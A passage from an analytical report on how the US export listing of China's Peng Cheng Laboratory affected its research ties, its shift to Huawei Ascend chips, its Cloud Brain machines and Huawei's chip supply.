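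The listing restricts conferences and work on technical standards less than it restricts purchases. Attending a conference or presenting published research needs no export licence. BIS also allows companies to share some less sensitive technology and software with listed parties when developing a technical standard. It introduced this rule after American companies became wary of working with Huawei on standards. The rule matters to the laboratory because its scientists help set technical standards.

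But organisations sometimes go further than the law requires. In May 2019, soon after BIS listed Huawei, the engineering association IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Publishers or universities could be similarly cautious with Peng Cheng's researchers, even where no licence is needed.

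The best available baseline for joint research is MERICS's count of AI papers with Europe-based colleagues, but it stops in 2022, so it cannot show whether collaboration fell after January 2025. MERICS does point to an effect on the laboratory's reputation. It wrote that Europeans hardly notice institutions like Peng Cheng until the US government restricts them, and used this case to warn about the risks of working with such laboratories.

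## Did the listing push the laboratory to Huawei's Ascend chips?

The listing did not push the laboratory to Ascend chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei announced an Ascend-based machine in November 2019, more than five years before the listing, and by 2021 researchers had trained a 200-billion-parameter language model on Ascend chips. If American policy steered the laboratory towards Huawei, the more likely causes are earlier measures, such as the listing of Huawei itself in May 2019 and the chip rules of October 2022. The 2025 listing may have made it harder to return to Nvidia, because it closed off the weaker Nvidia chips that the laboratory could have bought until then.

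### The first two machines

| Machine | Dates | Capacity | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain I | Running by November 2019 | 100 petaflops, number format not stated | Not named, probably Nvidia |
| Cloud Brain II | Announced November 2019, in use by 2021 | About 1.05 exaflops at 16-bit precision | 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 |
| Cloud Brain III | Partial trial operation from October 2026 | 10 exaflops running of 16 planned, probably at 16-bit precision | Chinese, maker not named |

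The figure for Cloud Brain I's capacity comes from the launch announcement for its successor, which CDRinfo's *Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory Plan to Build 1000 PFLOPS Cloud Brain* (2019) reported on 30 November. The announcement did not name the older machine's chips. Nvidia's V100 is the most likely candidate, since Huawei had only started selling the Ascend 910, its first chip for training large models, that August. About 800 V100s would deliver 100 petaflops at 16-bit precision. If Cloud Brain I did use V100s, the laboratory moved from Nvidia to Huawei between its first machine and its second.

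Cloud Brain II was a joint project with Huawei from the start. Its first phase used Huawei's Atlas 900, a cluster of Ascend processors and Kunpeng, Huawei's general-purpose processors. The partners planned to reach 1,000 petaflops in 2020. Hou Jinlong, a senior vice-president of Huawei, said at the launch that the company could offer an alternative to x86, the Intel and AMD processor design that dominates servers. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List six months earlier, so Huawei had an obvious reason to sell computers without American processors. The laboratory may also have been worried about US controls, but neither CDRinfo nor Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* mentions them as a motive.

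The laboratory's director described the machine in Gao, in *鹏城云脑开源生态与数据共享安全*, a slide presentation that includes results from June 2021. It has 4,096 Ascend 910s and 2,048 Kunpeng processors. Each Ascend 910 has a peak speed of 256 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the total is:

4,096 × 256 trillion = 1,048,576 trillion operations a second, or about 1.05 exaflops.

The advertised exaflop is therefore correct as a theoretical peak. For actual training speed, the slides cite MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times standard training jobs. In an image-recognition test, 1,024 Ascend 910s took 0.65 minutes and 1,024 Nvidia A100s took 0.58. The A100 has a higher peak speed (312 trillion operations a second). From peak speed alone, the Ascend cluster should have taken about 0.71 minutes, so it did slightly better than its specifications suggest. The slides also rank Cloud Brain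 II first among 256-chip clusters in a language test, at 2.69 minutes, but the Nvidia times listed beside it come from an earlier round of the benchmark.

### PanGu-α and later models

The best early evidence that the laboratory could do serious work on Ascend is a family of Chinese language models. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe three models, with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They trained the largest on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, half as many as Cloud Brain II contains. They also used Huawei's software: MindSpore, a framework for building and training models, and CANN, which connects such frameworks to the chips.

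The main difficulty was memory. The largest model has 207 billion parameters, which take up about 414 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an Ascend 910 has 32 gigabytes. Thirteen chips could barely hold the parameters, and training needs several times more memory than that. The team combined five techniques to spread the work:

- data parallelism, in which groups of chips process different parts of the training text and then combine their results;
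- operator-level parallelism, which splits a single large calculation between chips;
- pipeline parallelism, which gives successive layers of the model to different chips;
- optimizer parallelism, which divides up the extra data needed to update the parameters;
- rematerialisation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later.

This shows that a training job of that size ran on Huawei hardware. It is weaker evidence of how good the 200-billion-parameter model was, because Zeng and colleagues used the two smaller models when they tested answering from a few examples. Gao's slides likewise compare the smallest version with CPM, a Chinese model of the same size. PanGu-α did better on 11 of 16 tasks when given no examples and on 13 when given several.

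The slides list four more models in the series, for images, mixed media, translation between many languages, and networks of linked data. In 2023 the laboratory announced PengCheng Mind, another language model with 200 billion parameters, also built on Chinese chips. The laboratory's use of Chinese chips to run DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence, because running a finished model is much easier than training one.

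The laboratory may still be using Nvidia chips. The listing does not require it to give up cards it already owned, and individual research groups may well prefer them. The laboratory does not appear to have published a list of the chips its researchers have used since January 2025.

### What leaving Nvidia involves

Most AI code that runs on Nvidia chips uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Ascend chips can't run CUDA programs, so every routine a model depends on needs a Huawei equivalent, and engineers must write any that are missing. They must then check that the new version is fast enough and gives the same results.

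The laboratory was doing this work on a large scale in 2021. According to Gao, developers moved more than 70 models to MindSpore in three organised rounds, and these made up over 60% of the migrated models in MindSpore's public collection. Each batch had separate scheduled stages for migration, tuning of speed and accuracy, and acceptance. This effort gave the laboratory a reason to stay with Ascend whatever the US government did later.

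Number formats can also cause trouble. Nvidia's A100 supports bfloat16, a 16-bit format that the original Ascend 910 lacks. Half precision, the usual 16-bit format, has more digits than bfloat16 but a far narrower range. Its largest value is 65,504, and very small values become zero. Developers who switch to half precision usually multiply very small values by a large factor during training and divide them again afterwards, because otherwise the model may stop learning. The V100 doesn't support bfloat16 either, so a laboratory moving from V100s to Ascend 910s in 2020 would have avoided this problem.

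A large training job also needs fast links between chips, because the chips constantly exchange results and a slow connection leaves them idle. According to Gao's slides, the builders of Cloud Brain II therefore quadrupled the speed of each data link, from 25 to 100 gigabits a second, and added 48 switches and 4,096 optical modules so that all 512 nodes could communicate at full speed.

Huawei has since competed with Nvidia's better chips mainly by building fast links between its own. It sells "supernodes", groups of chips that share memory and behave much like one computer. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, says this is arguably where Huawei is most competitive. In July 2026 Peng Cheng Laboratory and an industry body, the Global Computing Consortium, published a white paper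 on supernodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *WAIC最安静的展品，和750个轰鸣的机房* (2026). The laboratory is therefore helping to define these machines as well as using them.

### Cloud Brain III

The newest machine is the only one the laboratory has put into operation since the listing. 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), a short notice on a financial website, reports that 10,000 petaflops of "domestic" computing power began trial operation in October 2026. Construction continues. 财联社's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), a news-agency report, gives the planned total as 16,000 petaflops. Neither source states the number format, but the total matches the planned 16 exaflops at 16-bit precision.

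The chips are probably Ascend, although the October notice does not name their maker. According to the notice, the machine uses a Chinese supernode design, and Huawei, the laboratory's partner since 2019, is a leading supplier of such systems. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes with the Ascend 910C by September, and that newer ones with the Ascend 950 had entered commercial use. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 supernode delivers about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so 33 or 34 of them, with roughly 12,800 chips in total, would be enough for the part of the machine now running.

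The timing makes it unlikely that the listing decided the choice of Ascend chips. Cloud Brain III was on the national infrastructure list for the 2021–2025 five-year plan, and by October 2022 the United States had closed off Nvidia's best chips to all Chinese buyers. The realistic Nvidia alternative in January 2025 was the H20, which is slow at training. It performs about 148 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so reaching 10,000 petaflops would have taken some 68,000 of them. The H20 is better at running finished models, which depends more on memory, so the listing may have deprived the laboratory of a useful option for that work. China's own instructions to use domestic chips in state-funded data centres would also have favoured Ascend.

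The machine's best-documented result is for storage. In June 2026 it came first on the IO500, a ranking of storage systems, with 603,334 points, according to 科技日报's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026). The score reflects how quickly a system reads, writes and finds files, which matters for feeding data to AI chips but doesn't measure the performance of the chips themselves.

### The 2026 science prize

On 8 July 2026 Cloud Brain won a first prize in China's State Science and Technology Progress Awards. The laboratory led the winning project, with Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University among its partners. 熊 (2026), in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, a report for the city newspaper *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily*, makes large claims for its influence:

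- it guided the building of 25 AI computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan;
- it led companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile to build more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 chips each;
- shipments of the related Chinese chips have passed one million;
- more than half of China's domestic large models have used its technology.

Sales of a million chips are plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025 alone. The claim that the laboratory's project caused all these sales is much less plausible, because US restrictions on Nvidia gave Chinese companies a separate reason to buy from Huawei. The newspaper gives no way to separate the two effects.

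The report also calls Cloud Brain II the first very large AI computing system made entirely in China, but at most its design was entirely Chinese. TSMC manufactured the original Ascend 910 in Taiwan, and no Chinese factory could mass-produce chips that advanced when Huawei and the laboratory were building the machine.

### How US controls reach Ascend

The laboratory remained exposed to US export policy after moving to Huawei, because the United States also restricts how Huawei makes its chips. The Commerce Department listed Huawei in 2019 and in 2020 extended its jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories make for the company with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

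Huawei nevertheless obtained more TSMC silicon. According to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Some TSMC dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that the department listed in January 2025.

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security went further and warned people against using the chips at all. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, move, service or use an item subject to the EAR while knowing that it is connected with a violation. The argument has three steps:

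1. Advanced Chinese AI chips are probably subject to the EAR, because their makers use American design software or production equipment.
2. Someone therefore probably needed a licence to send the design to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back. Huawei's involvement may have required one too.
3. Unless the department granted those licences, the chips probably involve a violation, and anyone who now uses them knowingly risks committing another.

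Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. BIS exempts those who obtain a chip solely to test its capabilities.

The guidance clearly covers Cloud Brain III if that machine uses the 910C. It applies less clearly to the Ascend 910s in Cloud Brain II, because TSMC could lawfully make chips for Huawei until September 2020. In practice, the warning adds little risk for a Chinese state laboratory that is already on the Entity List. The risk is greater for foreign companies that might rent time on the machines or help maintain them.

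### Huawei's supply

Shortages are a more practical limit on Ascend. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate.

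The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The United States restricts its sale to China, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei is getting around the shortage in several ways:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is easier to obtain |
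| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and some smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

If Huawei relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Ascend 950DT is also about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so the performance gap in actual use is probably wider.

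However, a national shortage would not necessarily prevent a favoured buyer from getting chips. The part of Cloud Brain III that is already running could be powered by about 12,800 chips, less than 1% of Huawei's estimated output this year. The laboratory is more likely to suffer from slower chips and less convenient software than from having too few chips.

### A listed neighbour

Another state computing institution in Shenzhen is on the Entity List, and its history at first seems like better evidence that a listing drives buyers to Chinese chips. BIS listed the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen in April 2021, also with a presumption of denial, according to the Federal Register. Five years later, the centre's LineShine machine ranked first on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It reached 2,198 petaflops at 64-bit precision in the ranking's standard test, compared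 with 1,809 for El Capitan in the United States.

LineShine uses neither Nvidia nor Ascend accelerators. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a machine with more than 22,000 nodes built around the LX2, a custom Chinese general-purpose processor with 304 cores and built-in units for the matrix calculations used in AI. The chip's maker and manufacturing process are not public. LineShine's theoretical peak at 16-bit precision is 11 exaflops, close to the figure for the part of Cloud Brain III now running, if that figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic.

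Hardware development began only in 2023, two years after the centre was listed and a few months after the United States restricted goods for supercomputers throughout China. By then the centre would have needed a Chinese design even if BIS had never listed it. The case that listing led to the use of Chinese hardware is weaker still at Peng Cheng Laboratory, because its Ascend machine was running years before the laboratory was listed.
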